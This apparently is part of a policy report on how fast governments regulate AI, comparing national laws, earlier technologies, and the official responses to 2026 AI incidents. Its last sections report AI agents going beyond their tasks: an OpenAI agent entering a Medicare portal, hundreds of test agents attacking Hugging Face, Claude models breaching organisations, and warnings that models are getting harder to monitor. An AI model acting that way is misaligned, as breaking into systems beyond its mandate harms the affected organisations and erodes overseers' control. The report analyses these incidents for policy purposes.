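China could move quickly because its agencies issued the regulations under existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so no legislature had to vote. The agencies consulted on a draft and weakened it in response. The draft would have made providers answerable for the accuracy of their training data, whereas the final text requires them to take effective steps to improve it. The agencies also exempted systems that a company doesn't offer to the public.

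The comparison with Europe is therefore partly between an agency rule and a statute. China's government has also planned a general AI law, and the State Council put a draft on its legislative programme for 2023, but it has since regulated mainly through narrower rules like these. Officials were still able to understand the new technology well enough to write something enforceable in four months, though that doesn't show the rules were good. The measures deal largely with what chatbots may tell the public, which Chinese regulators already knew how to police.

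### American states

US states have passed most of the country's AI laws. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills before state legislatures in 2026 and about 150 that became law in 2025. Only a few of these concern frontier models.

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025 he signed Wiener's SB 53, which relies more on transparency. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to get binding duties,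 and the veto accounts for about a year of that. Disagreement over what the law should require caused the delay, and the experts' report gave the second bill a better basis.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for six months before signing it in December. The final version takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced, and more than half of that time is a grace period for companies. The act passed the legislature faster than the other law but will take longer overall to come into force.

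Illinois's SB 315 would follow the California and New York laws but add independent audits. Lawyers at Goodwin reported in mid-June 2026 that the bill had passed both chambers and was awaiting the governor's signature. By this stage, a state could borrow most of a frontier AI law from other states, which shortens drafting considerably.

Colorado shows why the date of adoption is a poor measure of how fast a government regulates AI. Its legislature introduced and passed a broad law on high-risk AI in spring 2024, long before most governments had a bill, but much of the argument over the law came after it was adopted. Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking for changes, and its start date moved from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers,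 as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Two years after adopting one of the country's first broad AI laws, Colorado had not enforced its main duties against anyone.

Political opposition can also stop a state bill. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

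### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after the president tried to impose martial law. Broad agreement on the bill evidently mattered more than political calm. The Act took effect in January 2026, after a year of preparation, and the government then promised not to impose fines for at least another year. About 25 of the 32 months in the table come after the vote, and officials chose to give companies nearly all of that time.

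The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. More than 28 months later, it has not published a bill. A government with a large majority can introduce a bill whenever it has one ready, so procedure can't explain the delay. Ministers put the plan off in 2025, and the press reported at the time that they did so partly to stay aligned with Washington. Of the delays compared here, the UK's is the one most due to deliberate choice, and it has no end date.

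### Why Congress has passed no frontier law

By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, though it had legislated on narrower matters. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) note in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the defence act for 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A general law has run into a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws, known as preemption.

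Technology companies want a single national standard, but many state politicians of both parties want to keep their own laws, particularly while Congress offers nothing to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By November, Republicans were seeking votes for similar wording (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

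An executive order can't replace a statute, and the administration was also slow to carry this one out. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had not produced the evaluation of state laws that Trump wanted within 90 days (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). The legislative framework that the White House published in March was four pages of recommendations and imposed no duties.

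On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first serious attempt at a bipartisan compromise, a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the override. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would still restrict what states could demand of those developers.

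Delay makes this dispute harder to settle. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom points out that each new state law gives Congress more to override. That increases both the companies' need for a national standard and the number of people who would lose something if Congress passed one.

#### Competing bills and a reluctant president

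Members of Congress also disagree about the purpose of a federal AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals to make AI companies report incidents, to make them liable for hacking by their agents, to require a shutdown mechanism, and to ban superintelligence. One law could combine some of these. But a ban on superintelligence and a reporting duty rest on very different views of the danger, and a legislator who wants the ban may see the reporting duty as a way of avoiding it.

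*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in mid-September three senators were promoting AI bills, but none could give a date for a vote. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." By then the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower AI development, so industry opposition alone doesn't explain the lack of progress.

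Trump's resistance gives congressional leaders less reason to spend scarce time on an AI bill, because he may veto it. He has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, and in September he reached a voluntary accord with its leading companies. Without his consent, a bill's sponsors would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

#### The election and the lame-duck session

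The election calendar explains some of the delay in 2026. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House was due to begin a recess that week and return in early November, and some Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

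Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results give the new Congress a reason to act, but they also give Democrats a reason to wait until it convenes in January.

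Republicans have the opposite incentive. Obernolte hopes the House will pass the summer's bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to entrench weak AI regulation"). Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In an outline on 19 November, she proposed that federal law set a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go on without him. Bills that don't pass by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

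The outgoing Congress can still move quickly when enough members want the same thing. In September, senators introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, which would help supply data centres with power. The House sent it to Trump less than three months later, on 1 December. Opponents quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* complained that the bill had skipped the usual Senate hearings. Congress moved that fast partly by giving up scrutiny that might have improved the bill. Most of the FRONTIER Act's delay therefore comes from disagreement and each party's choice to hold out for better terms, with little due to unavoidable procedure.

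Democratic control of Congress won't remove the obstacles to passing an AI law in 2027. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so a bill would need at least four Republicans even if all 56 Democrats agreed. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming everyone votes. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on the core of a bill, or on whether it should override state law. But some Republicans now support limits on AI, and Nat Purser, who advocates mandatory audits, told the AP that she was more hopeful than a year earlier.

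At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, added that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. If Congress requires audits before those standards exist, companies and regulators could face the same problem that made the EU postpone its high-risk rules.

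## How fast governments acted on earlier technologies and in emergencies

Governments took between one month and just over three years to adopt the AI laws compared above, and often much longer to apply them. Whether that is slow depends on how long lawmaking usually takes and how quickly governments regulated earlier technologies.

### The normal pace of laws and rules

EU laws passed between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 17 months if Parliament and Council agreed at first reading, and 39 months if they needed a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). (OLP is the ordinary legislative procedure.) The service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86% were agreed at first reading, which makes the overall average about 20 months. The AI Act was agreed at first reading but took 38 months, more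 than twice the average for such laws. The Digital Omnibus took eight months. The averages cover only completed procedures, so proposals that stall permanently don't raise them.

In the United States, Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which then needs more time to write the rules. The Regulatory Review describes a study of almost 350 laws, passed over four decades, that gave the Interior Department new powers to make rules. The median time to a first draft was just over a year when Congress ordered a rule and many years when it only allowed one. Between 1976 and 1990, the department finished about 65% of its draft rules within a year and 90% within two. Even when Congress ordered a rule, it therefore took roughly two years to become binding.

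Other counts differ widely. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* finds a median of 401 days from the first official notice of a planned rule to its final publication, excluding time in court. But *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and experts blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts.

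A rule on testing frontier models might resemble a workplace standard more than an average rule, because the evidence is technical and the companies can afford to sue. Suppose Congress passed a frontier AI law in mid-2027 and told an agency to write the details. The agency would finish the rule in 2029 if it worked at the Interior Department's pace, which is within the claim's five-year period, but in 2034 if it took as long as workplace standards do.

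Deadlines help, but agencies often miss them. The Interior Department study found that deadlines made a prompt draft more likely. Yet Sylvester (2024) reports that US agencies missed over 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the total.

Scholars dispute how much procedure slows regulation. Many believe that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that agencies must go through so many steps that they struggle to issue useful rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* points out that this group includes a great many people with first-hand expertise in agencies. But The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites an analysis of 150 environmental rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Yackee and Yackee's *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025)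 surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found evidence that the agencies still issue numerous rules. If procedure isn't the main cause of delay, cutting it would save less time than its critics hope.

### Two ways to count

No comparable dataset covers the longer wait between a new technology and its first rules. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes on the literature, found few studies that compile such lags. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, and in most of them the length of the lag depends heavily on which starting date is chosen.

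| Rule | Counted from an early date | Counted from the event that prompted action |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years (first powered flight, 1903) | No single event |
| US vehicle safety law, September 1966 | 58 years (Ford's Model T, 1908) | 10 months (Ralph Nader's book) |
| EU data protection regulation, applied May 2018 | 6 years (proposal, January 2012) | No single event |
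| US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | Nearly 8 years (discovery of fission, 1938) | 12 months (Hiroshima) |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA, June 1976 | 3 years (first warnings, June 1973) | 16 months (Asilomar meeting) |
| US drug amendments, October 1962 | About 3 years (Senate hearings, 1959) | 3 months (US press reports on thalidomide) |
| US Patriot Act, October 2001 | – | 45 days (11 September attacks) |
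| US bank rescue act, October 2008 | 6 months (Treasury's contingency plan) | 18 days (collapse of Lehman Brothers) |
| UK Coronavirus Act, March 2020 | – | 8 weeks (first confirmed UK cases) |

In every case where an event prompted the rule, government acted within 16 months of the event. The decades shown in the table passed before the event, when few people with power thought the matter urgent.

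### Flight, cars and personal data

Aviation shows that a long delay before regulation isn't always neglect. There was little civil flying to regulate before the First World War ended, so the lack of a federal law did no great harm for most of the 22 years before the Air Commerce Act of 1926. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recounts that commercial interests pushed for safety standards because they believed the young industry needed them. No disaster forced the law. The Act let the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, argues that it set the course federal air regulation still follows.

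Cars are a clearer case of delay. Large numbers of Americans had died in crashes for decades before Congress took up vehicle safety comprehensively in 1966, and manufacturers at first resisted. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress cites an estimate of 49,000 deaths in 1965. Public attention to the problem was new. In November 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused manufacturers of putting style before safety. General Motors hired investigators to look into his private life, and its chief executive had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) counts 11 hearings and 46 witnesses in the year to that March, so senators had already gathered evidence when the scandal broke.

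The law passed quickly and created an agency to write standards that would force manufacturers to build safer cars. But by the mid-1980s, after heavy defeats in court, the agency had largely given up writing rules and relied on recalling defective vehicles instead, as Mashaw and Harfst describe in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a directive from 1995 that predated most uses of the internet. Companies in every sector held personal data, and many lobbied. Legislators took four years to adopt the GDPR and gave companies two more to prepare. Enforcement was also slow, partly because Ireland's regulator had to supervise many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. The regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, five years after the GDPR began to apply.

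By that standard the EU moved quickly on AI. *Accountability in AI* (2021) estimated that the EU went from general discussion of principles to a draft law about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. The paper warned that rules made this early may turn out to be ineffective.

### The atom, recombinant DNA and thalidomide

The US government was unusually well placed to act quickly on atomic energy because it owned the bombs and the factories and had known about the weapon for years before the public did. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, lawyers working with the War Department were drafting legislation in the months before the bombing of Japan. President Harry Truman endorsed the resulting May-Johnson bill on 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima.

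The law still took ten more months. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to the bill, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and critics thought it gave the military too much power. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute in December. Most of the year therefore went into a dispute over who should control the technology, much as Congress now disputes whether states or the federal government should regulate AI.

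The final Act put a civilian commission in charge, but the law couldn't stop other countries from building bombs, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Plans for international control failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a common lesson in studies of this period: a transformative technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, though most of them fail.

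Scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, before it had harmed anyone. In April 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in the most dangerous experiments, a conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research (*Asilomar Conference*). The conference, at Asilomar in California, ended on 27 February 1975, and the NIH issued its guidelines 16 months later. The NIH didn't need a new statute, because it could withhold grants from laboratories that broke the rules. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, also saved time by releasing the guidelines before the environmental impact statement was complete, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

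Companies that took no federal money didn't have to comply with the NIH guidelines. The feared dangers also failed to appear, but the NIH took two and a half years, until December 1978, to correct the guidelines, even though it could change them without Congress. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* calls the revision a long struggle.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Congress could respond within three months because it already had a bill. The US Food and Drug Administration recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much for drugs and advertisements were misleading them. The scandal gave his bill new support and shifted its focus to safety and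 testing. Since then, manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Critics say the longer approval process keeps some useful drugs from patients.

The new law came too late to protect Americans from thalidomide itself, but a 1938 law had allowed Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, to keep refusing approval, so the drug never went on general sale in the US. About 20,000 US patients still took it in an unregulated trial.

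### Laws passed in days

Emergency laws show how fast a legislature can move when it gives up most of its scrutiny. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. Intelligence agencies later used one section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public found out from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised the programme. The section was originally due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing it, and an expiry date is a safeguard only if legislators are willing to let the law lapse.

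By April 2008 the US Treasury had a contingency plan for failing banks. After Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal. The House voted down an expanded version, markets plunged, and a revised bill became law on 3 October. Congress authorised $700 billion, mainly to buy troubled mortgage assets, but within two weeks officials had decided to buy shares in banks instead, which the law's broad wording allowed. New rules to prevent another crisis came only with the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. In an AI emergency, governments might likewise provide money or temporary powers within weeks but take much longer to pass lasting regulation.

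The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, helped by a draft that officials had prepared for an influenza pandemic. The haste led to mistakes. Prosecutors who reviewed the first charges under the Act found that all of them were wrong.

### What the fast cases share

Four things seem to separate the fast cases from the slow ones: a visible shock, a small number of actors, state control over something those actors need, and a text prepared in advance. The prepared text appears most consistently. For atomic energy, thalidomide and all three emergencies, someone had already written a draft, a plan or a list of desired powers, and Berg's committee had set out the NIH's task before the Asilomar conference.

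State control also affected how fast governments acted. The US government owned the atomic plants, the NIH controlled research grants, and drug companies already needed the FDA's approval. The government had no comparable control over carmakers. A shock speeds up action but isn't essential, since the scientists at Asilomar acted on a warning.

Nine cases can't show how much each factor contributes. They were also chosen with hindsight, and all of them ended in a rule, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, senators had a bipartisan text on background checks for gun buyers by the following April, but it failed. A shock and a draft weren't enough because a determined minority could block the vote, and a minority could block a federal AI law in the same way.

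Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that it works. Congress first regulated steamboat boilers in 1838, but explosions continued, so it passed a stricter law in 1852. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares California's SB 1047 with earlier regulation that failed to prevent anticipated harm or had unexpected downsides. It recommends technical expertise and frameworks that can adapt.

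### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI shares some features with the cases where governments acted quickly. A few companies build nearly all frontier models, and legislators in most places can now borrow from laws or bills written elsewhere. But private companies own the models and most of the computers that run them, so no Western government controls AI the way Washington controlled nuclear technology after Hiroshima. Unlike drug companies, US AI developers don't need an agency's approval before releasing a product. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of actors with a copy can grow from one to thousands in a day.

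The precedents are least reassuring about timing, because governments often acted quickly only after the harm had begun. Congress acted within a year of Nader's book, but tens of thousands of people were already dying on the roads every year. Acting late still saved lives on the roads, but it would do much less against irreversible harm from AI.

Even a one-year delay, as with the Atomic Energy Act, would be long for AI, because at recent rates the time horizon would at least triple in that time. For irreversible harms, Kelsey's refusal is a better precedent than Congress's response, which took another three months, because she already had the legal power to refuse and the expertise to know when to use it.

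## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began breaking into other organisations' computers, and officials mostly had to wait for someone to tell them. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the US market because its maker had to bring the drug to her first, but nobody in government was in that position with the agents. The year's incidents are therefore a test of notice, the first stage of regulatory lag.

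Three cases have dates precise enough to count days from. The numbers in brackets are days since the event. For the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), they are days since detection, because nobody has said publicly when it began.

| Incident | Event | Detected | Disclosed | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August (54) | To the government, 10 September (83); to the public, 24 September (97) | Portal taken offline, 15 September (88); parliamentary hearing, 6 October (109) |
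| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July (5); OpenAI traces it to its agents, 20 July (9) | To the public, 16 July (5) | Senate probe, early September (about 60) |
| Attack on the DWP | Unknown | The DWP, 26 November (0) | To the public, 27 November (1) | Services taken offline, 26 November (0); investigation ordered, by 30 November (4) |

### The Medicare breach

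OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

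OpenAI discovered the breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by 12 August. It told nobody in Australia for another 29 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It then emailed a public address for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

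Of the 88 days between the breach and the shutdown, up to 54 passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, at least 29 more passed before it told the government, and the government took five to confirm the problem and act. If the law had required OpenAI to report within a day of discovery, the government would have learned of the breach about four weeks sooner. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the time before discovery. At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

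News also spread slowly within government. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, and the institute was contacted only after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had involved it. Some of the delay in telling the public was deliberate. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

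An internal briefing on 18 September rated the breach as low impact, with no regulatory implications. Six days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York, along with a taskforce to examine issues including whether OpenAI had broken the law. The facts had hardly changed, so the reaction probably had more to do with the politics of an American company's agent entering a Medicare system. The government is now considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, and it may introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach.

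### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and data, noticed its intruders much sooner. OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked it between 11 and 13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A victim with good monitoring can evidently detect such an attack without the developer's help, but learning why the agents did it is harder. An explanation took until 26 August, when OpenAI and the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

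Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe into OpenAI in early September, about two months after the attack (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In a letter published by UK Parliament after the attack, a parliamentarian asked British ministers basic questions about which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough.

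The attack affected what governments know mainly by leading OpenAI to search its records for similar behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search covers agent tests going back to November 2025. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the review and using its own models to help examine about 50 petabytes of data. No government could have done this search alone, because the records belong to OpenAI.

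Anthropic's disclosures followed a similar pattern. On 30 July it revealed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of at least the earliest incident three months or more after it happened.

### The attack on the DWP

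The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays pensions and benefits to around 20 million people. It detected an intrusion on the evening of Thursday 26 November and took its online services down at about 21:00 (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*). It told the public on Friday and confirmed a deliberate attack on Saturday (The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). By Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. Payments continued throughout.

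This was the fastest of the three official responses. The government itself was the victim, so nobody had to persuade ministers that the problem was theirs, and officials had the authority to switch off their own systems.

It is also the case with the weakest link to AI. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. But the government has not identified the attackers or the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did receive more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may reflect investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

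The NCSC also found that the weaknesses attackers exploited in this wave were not new, though AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the same was true of the attack on the DWP, ordinary security work might have stopped it, and a law on frontier models would have helped only if the attackers were using a model whose developer obeyed the law.

### Incidents that never become public

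Three publicised cases are a poor sample of the year's incidents. The table can't include incidents that nobody has detected yet, however long ago they began, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Very few of the 100 or more organisations OpenAI notified have published dates. Publicity also speeds up official action, because a prime minister can hardly ignore a breach that leads the news.

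Journalists introduce a bias in the opposite direction because they are more likely to pursue a case in which a company kept quiet for months, so the delay in the Medicare case may be longer than usual. Companies that search hard for incidents will also report more of them than companies that don't. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites, but that is reassuring only if its search was as thorough as OpenAI's.

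### Official responses and their legal force

Governments announced a good deal between September and the end of November.

| Response | Date | Legal force on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | None |
| White House accord | 29 September | None; voluntary |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Uses existing law |
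| UK defence measures | 12 October | None yet; several options under consideration |
| European Commission information requests | Reported by 24 November | Uses the AI Act |
| UK prime minister's plan | 30 November | None yet; bill pending and international agreement sought |

The White House accord is the most prominent government response and the weakest legally. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports. The companies may still keep to it, since several of their heads had already called for slower development or paused some training.

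Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Such a channel could help if one country's agents attacked the other's systems, provided the government making the call already knew what had happened.

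The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers is backed by law. But Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the inquiry doesn't show how fast the agency reacted to the attack.

In Europe, AI developers already have legal duties, and since August the Commission has been able to fine them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These were follow-up questions, and the Commission was still gathering information more than four months after the Hugging Face attack. Campaigners and researchers have urged it to use its further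 powers, which extend to removing models from the market. They point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to verify.

The British measures of 12 October were mostly plans. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised wider use of AI in government cyber defence. Pilots had already helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Ministers would also look at how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials had begun working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which the Cabinet Office thinks could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

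Liu counts a formal review or a funded programme as a real response, but not a speech. The FTC and Commission inquiries would pass this test, as would Britain's cyber defence programme, but the White House accord would probably fail. None of these steps had created a new duty for AI developers by the end of November.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. In their main conclusion, they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, which could lead to significant harm.

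The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the two claims behind this. The first is that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The second is that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". De Zoete and Burnikell see no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, though this doesn't establish that the techniques will fail. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* ("AI watchdog warns of self-developing successors"), the two also say that no known method can fully ensure that models act as their developers intend.

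They think automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027, according to the business publication Inc. Russia (2026), but they admit they don't know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Much of the letter's data also consists of the companies' internal estimates. The letter is a serious warning from people with unusual access, but it gives no probability and so no usable value for *T*.

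De Zoete and Burnikell are also concerned about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

Secrecy bears most directly on regulatory lag. Companies increasingly keep their most powerful models in-house for months, and may never release some of them. AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must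 be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Although Britain has one of the more capable testing bodies, a company or a foreign government can delay its access to new models.

### Burnham's plan for 2027

Burnham cited the letter on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other committees. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should also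 serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

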